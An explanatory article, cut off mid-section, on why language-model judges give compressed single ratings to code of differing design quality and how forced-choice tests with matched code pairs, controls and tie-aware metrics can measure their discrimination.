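# Score compression in single ratings of code, and what forced choice between two designs reveals

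## Two ways to ask an assistant about code quality

Coding assistants are chat programs that use large language models to write, explain and review software. Developers also use them to grade code, by pasting in a file and asking for a score out of ten. Researchers do the same in bulk. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies that use a language model to evaluate the products of software work, most of which deal with generated code. A language model used this way, whether as a chat assistant or an automated grader, is called a judge. A judge can give the same high score to programs of unequal quality, and the score alone does not show whether the judge missed the difference or noticed it but did not reflect it in the score.

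Two programmers each write a small module that processes orders for an online shop. It checks that the goods are in stock, works out the price with discounts and tax, charges the customer's card, saves the order and sends a confirmation email. One programmer writes five short classes, one for each job, plus a sixth that calls them in turn. The other puts everything into a single class called OrderManager, where the tax rules sit next to the email text and the database calls. Both versions are about 150 lines long, pass the same tests and look the same to customers. A developer shows each version to an assistant in a fresh conversation and asks how good the code is out of ten, and the assistant gives both a 9.

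By textbook standards, the OrderManager version is the worse design. Anyone changing a tax rule has to edit a file that also charges cards, and nobody can test the pricing without involving the database. Programmers call a class that does too much a god class. *Complexity concentration as a god-class and god-method detector* (2026) traces the idea to Riel, who named it, to Fowler, who catalogued it as Large Class, and to Lanza and Marinescu, who turned it into a rule that flags a class when several measurements pass their thresholds together.

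### Three explanations for two nines

Each 9 is a single rating, meaning the judge scored one version without seeing the other. Research papers also call this an "absolute" or "pointwise" rating. When both versions get equal ratings, there are three possible explanations.

The judge may lack discrimination, the ability to respond differently, and in the right direction, to better and worse versions of a design. Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code*, tested something close to the OrderManager flaw. They injected methods from unrelated classes into well-focused Java classes and questioned three sizes of the DeepSeek-R1 model about the result. This flaw is low cohesion, which means that the parts of a module don't belong closely together. They also tested coupling, which is how heavily separate modules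 depend on each other. In the simplest conditions, the largest model scored 0.825 for cohesion on the F1 measure, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On coupling, the same model scored 0.89 when it only had to confirm or deny a statement, 0.61 when it had to find the problem unaided, and 0.27 when the input also contained irrelevant classes. Current models are much stronger, so the pattern matters more than the figures. A bare request for a score out of ten resembles the unaided task because it doesn't mention cohesion or coupling. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on reviewing student code, lists naming the design principles in the prompt among the patterns that worked well.

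The judge may also see a difference between the designs and still give both a 9. If it would rate one version 9.3 and the other 8.8, a scale of whole numbers rounds both to 9. Score compression is the use of so few points of a scale that work of different quality receives the same or nearly the same score. At the top of the scale it becomes a ceiling effect, because better work can't receive a higher score. For a judge that never awards a 10, the ceiling is 9. Scores bunch up like this because of both the models and the way people word the scale.

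*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a closely similar result, though mostly for general chat answers; only three of its 29 tasks involved coding. The rival answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When the two OpenAI models serving as judges were asked which answer was better, they still picked winners, and on average about 86% of the repeated verdicts on a question agreed with the majority. Yagubyan concludes that the comparison overstates a quality difference for which the scores give little evidence. The difference could also be real, with the scores too coarse to register it. The data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody had established beforehand which answer was better. This is a reason to use pairs built so that one member is known to be better.

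Alternatively, the judge may be able to tell the two designs apart perfectly well and give both a nine because equal ratings are correct. At 150 lines, with one maintainer and no plans to grow, the OrderManager version might never cause trouble. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) treat modularity, splitting a program into small independent units, as a matter of preference so long as the code works. The 25 software engineers they surveyed confirmed that its importance depends on the requirements of the company and the project. The threshold rules for god classes also support equal ratings, since a class this small can have the shape of a god class and stay under the limits.

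Repeating the single rating may not help if the score is 9 every time. The other format is the forced choice, which shows the judge both versions and requires it to name the better one, with no tie allowed. A judge that cannot tell the designs apart has to guess, and over many pairs it will pick the better design about half the time. If it picks the better design in 85 pairs out of 100, and nothing else about the pairs is influencing its choice, then it can tell them apart, whatever scores it gave. A forced choice cannot separate a difference that the scale hides from a difference too small to matter, because the judge cannot reply that the choice makes no difference. For that, the judge must be allowed to return a tie verdict, an explicit answer that neither version is better.

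### Design quality is not correctness

The example assumes that both versions work. Correctness means that a program does what its specification requires, and tests can check much of it. Design quality is how easily people can understand, test and change the program afterwards. Most of what matters here is maintainability, which Saad and colleagues divide into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. OrderManager always charges the right amount but does badly on most of these five qualities.

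Much of the published evidence on judges concerns correctness and doesn't necessarily apply to quality. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judging what code does from judging its quality, and studies only what code does. Each of its pairs contains one correct and one incorrect program. When judges scored the programs one at a time from 1 to 5, roughly half the pairs tied. Each tie was a mistake because only one program was correct. A tie between two working designs might be a mistake or sound judgement, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two.

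Many prompts ask about correctness and code quality at once. One in *Style, Not Self* (2026) tells the judge to consider correctness first and code quality second, and to reply with only the letter A or B. That is sensible for choosing which solution to use, but unreliable as a test of design. A judge that suspects a bug in one version, rightly or wrongly, will choose the other, and its answer then carries no information about design. A test of design therefore needs a matched pair, two versions of the same program that behave alike and differ in one chosen aspect of design.

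A scale can also keep the two qualities apart. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) scores a program by the work it still needs before release. Programs that malfunction score from 0 to 2. A working program gets 3 if it needs major restructuring, 4 if it needs minor tidying, and 5 if it is ready to ship. On this scale, the separated version of the order module might get a 5 and the OrderManager version a 3, if we accept that the class needs breaking up.

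The judges in that study did badly at the design end of the scale. They reached only 5 to 15 at picking out the 5s among working programs, on a correlation measure where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The simplest judging method reached 35 to 40 at separating working programs from the rest. The judges' scores were also too low on average, so scores don't always crowd at the top. As with the two nines, the result doesn't show whether the judges missed the design flaws or noticed them but failed to turn them into the right number, because they saw each program on its own.

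### Where the two formats come from

The single rating comes from school marks. William Farish, an examiner at Cambridge, is usually credited with introducing them in 1792. Before then, examiners read the papers and published a ranking of the students. Farish had the examiners score each answer and add up the scores.

Paired comparison got its theory in 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how to turn answers of "better" and "worse" into distances. The method applies to weights and shades of grey, and equally to handwriting and children's drawings, whose excellence has no physical unit. Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The impression that one specimen makes on an observer fluctuates from occasion to occasion, and the standard deviation of that fluctuation is the specimen's "discriminal dispersion".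 Each time, the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. Two specimens of nearly equal merit will trade places often and two very unequal ones almost never, so the proportion of wins measures how far apart they lie:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the specimens on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. x₁₂ is the share of occasions on which specimen 1 wins, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve. In the simplest case, where the dispersions are equal and the correlation is zero, the distance between the specimens is 1.414 times x₁₂, in units of one dispersion. If an observer prefers specimen 1 on 76 occasions out of 100, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the specimens are one unit apart. At 50 out of 100, the distance is zero. Thurstone stated the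 law for comparisons in which the observer may not answer "equal". He later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, and wrote that the law's main characteristic is perhaps that it doesn't depend on any physical measurement. This suits software design, which has no agreed physical unit.

Gustav Fechner introduced a similar method to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, in the nineteenth century. In a two-alternative forced choice, a very dim light might appear at either the top or the bottom of a display, and the observer must name one of the two, even if they saw nothing. Signal detection theory, which electrical engineers developed in the early 1950s, explains why this helps. An observer who meets one stimulus at a time and must answer yes or no needs a criterion, a level of evidence that is enough for a yes. A cautious observer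 and a bold one with equally good eyes will then give different answers. An observer with two alternatives only has to pick the one with stronger evidence, so caution doesn't affect the answer. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes such tasks as "often considered criterion-free". Observers may still favour one position, as Düvel and Kopiez (2022) point out in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*.

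*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how much a criterion can conceal. Participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared to one side, and 28.6% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told participants about the line and made them choose which side it had been on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A follow-up experiment included trials with no line, which let the researchers work out that participants as a group leaned towards answering "no". The finding applies to the group and does not show that any particular participant had seen the line.

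A judge's 9 may work like those denials. It depends on how much has to be wrong with a program before the judge takes off another point. A forced choice removes that threshold, which is why researchers prefer it for testing perception. The comparison with human vision is limited, though, because the participants saw the line once and the forced question was about that same glimpse, while a judge in a forced choice reads both programs together and can compare them line by line. Jiang and colleagues attribute the many ties in their single ratings to the lack of this direct comparison. So a judge that succeeds at the forced choice can tell the designs apart when it sees both, but we don't know whether it detected the difference at all when rating one version alone. Thurstone anticipated the related problem that contrast between two specimens in the same judgement can exaggerate the distance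 between them.

There is also a practical argument for the single rating. In discussing a study of whether listeners can tell a real guitar amplifier from a digital imitation, Düvel and Kopiez favour playing one recording at a time, because that is how people hear music. Similarly, a developer who asks for a review usually has only one version of the code.

### An order without a level, a level without an order

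A forced choice shows which design the judge thinks is better, but not how good either one is. The zero point of Thurstone's scale is arbitrary, so adding the same amount to both positions doesn't change the predicted choices. If both order modules wrote customers' card numbers to a log file, the judge would still have to name one the better design, and its answer would look the same as a choice between two excellent programs. A judging prompt in *CriterAlign* (2026) requires the judge to choose the solution that better meets the criterion, even if both are flawed in different ways. A single choice also doesn't show how much better the winner is.

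A single rating gives a level if the points on the scale have defined meanings. A 3 on Wang and colleagues' scale means the code should be restructured before release, which a team could not learn from any number of wins over other programs. The level can still be badly wrong. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) found that a judge assessing correctness approved 61% of one model's answers that Python could not parse. Two ratings also may not rank the designs, as the two nines show. A team deciding which order module to keep needs that ranking, but the judge's preference for the separated version doesn't show whether either module is fit to merge.

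## Building pairs of code versions that differ in design

The two order modules from the opening example would make a poor matched pair. Two people wrote them independently, so they differ in names, comments and layout as well as in how they divide the work. If a judge preferred the separated version, any of these differences could be the reason. A usable pair starts from a single program, which the tester copies and edits in one respect. The procedure has five steps:

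1. Choose a working program that has tests, or write tests for it.
2. Change one design property in a copy and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the same tests on both versions to confirm that they behave alike.
4. Bring the versions as close together as possible in length, comments and formatting.
5. Write down which version is better, in what respect and why, before any judge sees the pair.

The label has to be set before the answers are collected, because almost any choice between two programs looks reasonable once it has been made. The table lists an edit for each of five design properties, along with a side effect of each edit that could reveal the answer.

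| Property | Worse version | Better version | Side effect to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | The checkout class creates its own payment gateway | The class receives a gateway from outside | An extra parameter |
| Cohesion | One class prices orders and sends emails | Each job has its own class | More lines |
| Duplication | Two functions each contain the discount rule | Both functions call a shared one | Fewer lines |
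| Naming | A variable named `balance` holds the discount | The variable's name is `discount` | Longer names |
| Error handling | Functions return −1 on failure and every caller checks for it | Functions raise an exception and one place handles it | Different outcomes for the customer |

Some of these edits unavoidably change the code's length. Splitting a class adds lines, and eliminating duplication removes them. Padding the shorter version would add another design flaw, so it is better to include both kinds of edit in the set. If the judge picks the better version both when it is longer and when it is shorter, a preference for long or short code can't explain its choices.

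### A worked pair

Both versions below take payment for an order. In version A, code outside the class supplies the payment gateway, the component that contacts the card company:

```python
class Checkout:
    def __init__(self, gateway):
        self.gateway = gateway

    def pay(self, order):
        return self.gateway.charge(order.card, order.total)

checkout = Checkout(CardGateway())
```

In version B, the class creates the gateway itself:

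```python
class Checkout:
    def __init__(self):
        self.gateway = CardGateway()

    def pay(self, order):
        return self.gateway.charge(order.card, order.total)

checkout = Checkout()
```

The two versions have the same number of lines, the same names and no comments, and A is 16 characters longer. The label would be that A is better on coupling, because a test can give `Checkout` a fake gateway and the shop can change payment providers without editing the class. The tests should call `checkout.pay`, which works in both versions. A test that builds its own `Checkout()` would fail on A, even though customers would notice no difference.

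Suppose the tester had instead asked a coding assistant to improve version B, and it returned this:

```python
class Checkout:
    """Clean, testable payment handling."""

    def __init__(self, payment_gateway):
        self.payment_gateway = payment_gateway

    def pay(self, order):
        if order.total <= 0:
            raise ValueError("Order total must be positive")
        return self.payment_gateway.charge(order.card, order.total)

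checkout = Checkout(CardGateway())
```

The new version's coupling is as good as version A's, but its other differences from B make the pair unusable. It has nine lines of code where B has six, longer names, a comment that praises the code, and a check that rejects any order with a total of zero, so a customer whose voucher covers the full price can no longer check out. A judge that prefers this version to B could be responding to any of these changes.

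Models often make edits like this when they rewrite code. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a model asked to make well-structured code more readable also cut comments, renamed things and made changes that the code didn't need. Longer variable names and self-affirming comments are a particular problem because they tend to make judges view equivalent code more favorably, according to *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025). The rewritten version also may not be better. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found that simply telling models to write higher-quality code increased the number of maintainability issues flagged by automatic checkers, for all four models in the main experiment.

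The check for a zero total would also pass a test suite with no free orders. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often tests miss such changes. They had six models simplify or speed up short Python programs, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs, a method called differential fuzzing. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently from the original. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, the existing tests missed 202, about 6% of all rewrites examined. The models are now old, but the method is still worth using. For code like `Checkout`, a tester can substitute a gateway that only records its calls, feed both versions the same random orders and compare the records.

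### Who decides which version is better

The edit alone can be enough to label the pair. If a tester takes a well-designed class and makes it depend on one particular gateway, the edited version is more tightly coupled by definition. That label is certain, but it doesn't establish that the coupling will ever slow anyone down. For a broader claim, the tester needs static analysis, experts or a record of later maintenance work.

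Static analysis tools inspect code without running it, are inexpensive to run and give consistent results. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) compares several of them with experts' assessments of Java files. It uses AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen hard-to-maintain file as worse than a randomly chosen easier one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. CodeScene's Code Health score reached 0.95, Microsoft's Maintainability Index 0.89 and SonarQube's estimate of repair time 0.86, while the average individual expert reached 0.83. But these comparisons are between whole files, and two versions that differ by one edit are harder to rank. Code that scores well with a tool can also be rated poorly by other judges. When Kadam had models revise code in response to an analyser's warnings, a judge rated the revised code lower for every model. If the label comes from an analyser, the test measures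 whether the judge agrees with the analyser.

The 0.83 is also a reason to have several experts label each pair independently, without knowing which version the tester meant to be better. Even if they agree, their judgement may hold only for some maintainers. In *Evaluating the effect of a delegated versus centralized control style*, Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004) had 99 professional consultants and 59 students modify one of two Java programs for running a coffee machine. According to Arisholm's lecture slides, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, the front panel in the centralised design contains the prices, the ingredients and the instructions for making every drink. In the delegated design, the front panel calls a product object, which makes the drink from its own recipe. The design experts Rebecca Wirfs-Brock and Alistair Cockburn both favoured the delegated design.

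Senior consultants did work faster on the design that spread the work across many objects. Undergraduates and junior consultants had serious trouble understanding that design and performed far better with the centralised one. Arisholm suggests that novices trace through the code step by step, which is harder when the work passes from object to object. OrderManager and its separated counterpart differ in much the same way, so a label for that pair should specify whether the maintainer is a novice or experienced, and the question put to the judge should specify the same maintainer.

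Maintenance effort seems the most direct evidence, but it is slow to collect and hard to interpret. For *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues hired six developers for three to four weeks each to work on four Java systems that different companies had built to the same specification. A plug-in recorded how long each developer spent on each file. The study covered 12 code smells (recognisable signs of poor design), including the god class. After adjustment for file size and the number of changes, none of the smells was significantly associated with more effort, and one was associated with less. Files with a smell were on average twice as long as those without, so length can distort the results of studies of human developers as well as tests of judges. Adjusting for size may also hide real extra effort, because a god class is partly a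 problem of size. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, still finds the evidence on effort inconsistent.

Coding agents now make this kind of label much easier to produce. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes a method in which an agent carries out a second task that builds on the code from a first, and tests check the result. The label can still depend on the choice of measure. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which used six pairs of clean and messy code and 33 tasks, the agent finished its tasks equally often in both versions, but it reopened already-edited files about a third less often in the clean code.

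Labels can also come from the choices developers make in ordinary use. Mittal, Shar and colleagues tested how well 13 judges predict those choices (*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, ICML, 2026). They collected about 500 pairs from each of three settings: code completion in an editor, chat, and edits made on request. Each pair held two model-written answers, one of which a developer had picked. The best judge in each setting beat guessing by only 6 to 18 percentage points, even after the researchers excluded every pair on which the judge's choice changed when the answers swapped places.

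The judges did badly, but the labels aren't very reliable either. The researchers had other people label 30 pairs from each setting, and the majority agreed with the original developer on 25 of the completions, 21 of the chat answers and 20 of the edits. The samples are small, but a judge can hardly be expected to match one developer's choice much more often than other people do. The answers in a pair also differed in many ways. In one pair, the developer chose a completion that spelled out a starting case, while five of the eight judges with a stable preference chose a more minimal one. Either choice is defensible as design. A judge could do badly against labels like these and still recognise tight coupling every time, so a test of design needs labels that refer to a named property.

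### How existing sets were built

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodePrefBench, an early benchmark of code preferences. None of its 1,364 pairs isolates a design property. In 660 pairs, one program is correct and the other isn't, according to tests. Another 352 differ in speed, measured in processor instructions, and 207 differ in security, according to a static analyser. The researchers removed comments from all of these. The other 145 pairs record developers' preferences. To make them, the researchers had a model write eight solutions to each of 309 tasks and kept the two whose text differed most, which is close to the opposite of a matched pair. *Themis* (2026) presents a newer benchmark that draws on 13 datasets and has five criteria, including readability and maintainability.

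Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, came closer to design quality. They built training data for models that write code from 120,833 solutions to programming problems, all of which passed their tests. For 9,077 pairs, they matched a solution in which the analyser Pylint had found a code smell with a randomly chosen smell-free solution to the same problem. Another 3,392 pairs matched the most complex solution to a problem with the least complex, measured by the number of independent paths through the program, and 3,349 matched the longest with the shortest. The two programs in a pair may use entirely different algorithms, which would make the reason for a judge's choice unclear in a test, though it does little harm in training data. The complexity pairs also leave out solutions of intermediate complexity.

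The cohesion and coupling tests by Saad and colleagues are the closest to the procedure described here. The researchers used a program to alter classes from 210 open-source Java projects, so every label follows from the edit. One of their three coupling edits is the change from version A to version B above. Another keeps the gateway parameter but ignores it, which makes the flaw harder to spot. In the cohesion tests, the injected methods came from one to nine classes, and the researchers confirmed that the groups of methods neither called each other nor shared data. They gave each altered class a random name, such as GeneratedClass1a2b3c4d, so the name couldn't reveal the flaw. They also removed comments and sampled equally from four bands of prompt length.

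As the number of source classes rose, the largest model's score for sorting the methods into their original groups fell from 0.44 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model only had to confirm whether two methods belonged together, its performance barely changed. The models saw one altered sample at a time, so the data include no forced choices. A fair partner for each altered class would contain the same methods, divided among separate classes. The original class wouldn't quite work, because it is shorter and does less.

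In *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) did produce pairs, though to test whether coding agents can repair bad design. They had an agent insert one of seven smells into clean code from seven Python projects. They then ran the tests that exercise the altered methods, sent any failures back to the agent for correction and discarded the cases that failed again, which left 294. The better version in each pair is real code that people wrote and maintain. But a model wrote the worse version, so a judge might pick the better one just by recognising model-written code. Mechanical edits like those of Saad and colleagues avoid this problem, and so does having one author write both versions.

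### Small, moderate and large differences

A set of pairs should contain design differences of several sizes. If all of them are large, the judge may give one version a 9 and the other a 5, which leaves no equal ratings to explain. If all of them are small, the judge may do no better than guessing in the forced choice, and the tester can't tell whether the judge can't detect that property at all or just needs a bigger difference. With a range of sizes, the tester can find the point where single ratings become equal and the point where forced choices drop to chance. The judge can detect the differences between those two points, but its single ratings don't show them.

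In the coupling example, a small difference might be one class that creates its own gateway. A moderate difference might be a class that creates all five of its collaborators, and a large one might be a whole module of such classes. Experts should confirm this ranking, because the number of edits doesn't measure how much they matter.

Small differences take many more pairs to detect. If a judge picks the better version 76% of the time, about 30 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing the judge's choices from guessing at the usual 5% significance level. At 57%, it takes about 400 pairs. These figures assume independent pairs, so 400 edits to the same ten programs would provide less evidence.

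The set also needs control pairs, whose right answer is known in advance. The simplest contains two identical versions. If the judge must pick one, it should choose each position about equally often over many such pairs, and if ties are allowed, it should declare a tie every time. A second control pairs a working program with one that is plainly broken, such as a checkout that charges every customer twice. A judge that gets this wrong probably isn't reading the code or following the question. Getting it right doesn't show that the judge can assess design, because the flaw is in correctness. A third control keeps the design the same and changes only the surface, such as the order of the methods, to test whether the judge treats a cosmetic difference as a real one. The controls should be mixed in with the other pairs and look like them.

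Finally, the set should keep the pairs that have no clear winner. Liu and colleagues excluded ties from CodePrefBench because of their "inherent ambiguity", and developers could skip pairs they considered equal. Of the 309 tasks in the preference part, only 145 yielded a pair on which the three developers didn't conflict. Excluding ties is reasonable for a forced choice, since a pair without a better version has no right answer. But if every pair in the set has a winner, a tie verdict is always wrong, and the test rewards judges that never declare one.

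Such pairs need their own labels, fixed in advance like the others. If all the experts see no meaningful difference, the label is a tie. If half prefer one version and half the other, the tester should record the votes instead of calling it a tie. Sometimes a more precise question settles the disagreement. A tie is a defensible verdict on the two coffee-machine designs if the question doesn't say who will maintain them, but it is a mistake if the question specifies junior developers.

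## Rating each version alone and measuring score compression

Once the pairs have labels, the tester collects single ratings. Small details of the procedure can change these ratings as much as the difference between the two designs does.

### Collecting the ratings

Each version goes to the judge in a fresh conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off. Nothing in the prompt should hint that a second version exists. A file named `checkout_v2.py`, a comment about a recent refactoring or a request to rate "the improved code" could lead the judge to imagine the other version and compare the two. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, similarly has its judge score each completion alone, without being told which model wrote it. On 450 completions, the judge's scores correlated at 0.81 with those of human raters, although the scores measured relevance and helpfulness,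 not design.

The scale should stay the same for every item and have a description for each level. For a test of maintainability, it might look like this:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | A typical change affects one place, and each part is testable alone |
| 7–8 | Most changes are easy, but one or two parts do work that belongs elsewhere |
| 5–6 | A typical change affects several places |
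| 3–4 | Most changes require some restructuring first |
| 1–2 | Rewriting the code would cost less than changing it |

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a scale of this kind for solutions to mathematical problems, where a 10 was complete and rigorous and a 5 or 6 lacked key arguments. Changing the range halfway through would make the ratings hard to compare. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compares ten judges on general answers written by GPT-5-mini and finds that the numeric range affects the scores, though stronger judges are generally less sensitive to it.

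Both versions also need the same accompanying information, such as what the program is for and who will maintain it. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, had four models estimate whether 517 contest submissions would pass. The models' AUC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.13 to 0.30 higher when they saw the problem statement instead of just an identifier for the problem. The forced choice later in the test should use the same information and the same wording of the criterion. Otherwise, a difference between the two formats' results could come from the changed information or wording.

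The tester shuffles all the versions, including those from the control pairs, into one list and has the judge rate the whole list several times, reshuffling each time. If the judge rated all the better versions on Monday and all the worse ones on Friday, an update to the judge model on Wednesday could look like a difference in design.

The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the difference being measured. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times on every solution and found that the average of eight runs typically differed from the average of all 64 by no more than 5% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, that is an error of up to half a point, which could easily exceed the difference between the two versions in a matched pair.

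The whole run is also worth repeating on another day. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, did this after losing the original files from a study of how well models restore meaningful names to code recovered from compiled programs. The repeat used 128 model calls with identical inputs and cost $1.19. The main conclusions held, but the smallest detectable effect grew by 44%.

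Finally, before collecting any replies, the tester needs a rule for turning each one into a number, because a judge may answer "8 or 9" or give no score. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that every report state the score range, the extraction rule and whether the scores are the numbers the judge wrote or averages weighted by the model's probability for each possible score.

### Measuring compression

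Suppose a judge rates both versions in 50 pairs and gives seventy 9s, twenty 8s and ten 7s. Four measures describe how much of the scale it used:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top scores | Ratings at the highest score used | 70% |
| Distinct scores | Number of different scores given | 3 |
| Spread | Standard deviation | 0.66 |
| Effective number of scores | 1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) | 1.9 |

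The effective number comes from *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026). The sum in the brackets is the chance that two ratings picked at random are equal. A judge that used five scores equally often would have an effective number of 5. This judge's is just under 2 because it gave so many 9s.

A count of distinct scores can mislead, because a score given once counts as much as one given a thousand times. When Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 chat answers from 0 to 100, the judges used 33 to 37 of the 101 available scores, but the effective number of scores was only 7 to 10. Between 75% and almost 100% of the scores were multiples of five. The count also depends on how many items the judge rates. With only a third of the answers, the count fell from 37 to 28, while the effective number barely changed.

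The standard deviation has a different weakness, because it can be large even when a judge uses only two scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 15 law essays only scores of 3.5 or 7.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses. The four-point gap produces a large standard deviation, which on its own would suggest that the judge uses the scale well.

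None of the four measures compares the two members of a pair. A judge that gives both versions of every simple program a 9 and both versions of every complicated one a 6 varies its scores but still ties every pair. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-5's scores for chat answers on a scale from 0 to 100. About three quarters of the variance in the scores came from differences between prompts. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

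Three more measures therefore deal with pairs. The rate of equal ratings, t, is the share of pairs in which both versions get the same score. Accuracy on unequal pairs, a, is the share of the remaining pairs in which the better version scores higher. Tie-adjusted accuracy combines the two:

tie-adjusted accuracy = a × (1 − t) + t / 2

Each tie counts as half because someone choosing from the ratings alone would have to guess between tied versions and would be right half the time. If 60% of pairs have equal ratings and the judge is right on 75% of the rest, the tie-adjusted accuracy is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.60, only ten percentage points better than guessing. Landesberg measured nearly the same figures on 7,000 pairs of chat answers, with 59.8% equal ratings, 75.2% accuracy on the others and a tie-adjusted accuracy of 60.5%.

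The combined figure is no substitute for its two parts, because very different judges can share it:

| Judge | Equal ratings | Accuracy on unequal pairs | Tie-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ties | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Often ties | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Usually ties | 80% | 100% | 60% |

The judge that never ties has poor discrimination, and a finer scale wouldn't help it. The judge that usually ties is never wrong when it gives different scores, which makes it the most promising candidate for a forced choice. The formula excludes pairs labelled as ties, since an equal rating is correct for them.

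Some standard statistics conceal ties. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and the version called tau-b adjusts for ties in a way that can overstate the accuracy of a judge with compressed scores. In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Tau-b is about 0.82, while tau-a, which doesn't adjust for ties, is 0.67. Anyone using these verdicts to find the best answer would pick A only half the time.

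Averaging repeated ratings can hide ties. Suppose the separated order module gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8 in five runs, and OrderManager gets 9, 9, 9, 8 and 8. The averages are 8.8 and 8.6, so the pair counts as unequal and correctly ordered. But if we compare every rating of one module with every rating of the other, 14 of the 25 comparisons are ties, eight favour the separated version and three favour OrderManager, which gives a tie-adjusted accuracy of 60%. A developer who asks for each rating only once will usually see a tie, so the tester should report the results for individual ratings alongside those for averages.

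### Nine models and 12 Java classes

In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) ran a very similar test for readability, which is narrower than design quality but closer to it than correctness is. They took 12 classes from the OpenJDK project (two from Java's standard library and ten from its demonstration programs) and made three edited copies of each. The first had no comments. The second used the names of vegetables and spices, such as "potato" and "parsley", for variables and methods. The third had fixes for the code smells that the static analyser SonarQube reported.

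Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B, rated every version ten times. The prompt asked for a readability score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation, without describing the levels. Each edit produced 108 comparisons, one for each combination of class and model. Counting the cells in the published tables gives these results:

| Edit | Scores that fell | Scores that rose | Unchanged |
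|---|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 40 | 9 | 59 |
| Confusing names | 96 | 0 | 12 |
| Code smells fixed | 14 | 16 | 78 |

For the comments, the paper's text reports 47 changed scores, 38 down and nine up, but its table shows 49. By either count, more than half the scores did not change. GPT-4o lowered its score for one class out of 12, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its scores for nine.

The confusing names had a much larger effect. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its scores by 54% and GPT-4o lowered its scores by 12%. SonarQube, which doesn't assess what a name means, registered no change.

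The models seem to have used the 0–100 scale in coarse steps. Eleven of the score drops after comment removal were exactly 11.8%, which matches a drop from 85 to 75. With steps that large, a flaw worth two or three points would usually have left the score unchanged.

After the researchers fixed the code smells, scores rose about as often as they fell, and most of these changes may be noise. Three of the 12 classes had no smells, so their code stayed the same, but the models rated them again with the rest. Seven of the 27 scores for these three classes changed (26%), compared with 23 of the 81 scores for the fixed classes (28%).

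Repeating the ratings didn't reveal this noise. GPT-4o-mini gave one of the untouched classes the same score in all ten runs of each batch, but the second batch's score was 11.8% lower. A statistical test based on the variation within each batch would attribute that drop to an edit, even though the class was never edited. Across the whole study, all ten ratings were identical in 385 of the 432 sets. Ten identical scores are therefore weak evidence of what the judge would give in another batch, which is why the procedure above mixes the versions together and reshuffles them for each repeat.

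### Two readings of an unchanged score

The 59 scores that didn't change after comment removal look like compression, but they could also be correct. Simões and Venson's only check on whether their edits changed the code's readability was to compare the models' ratings with SonarQube and an older readability classifier.

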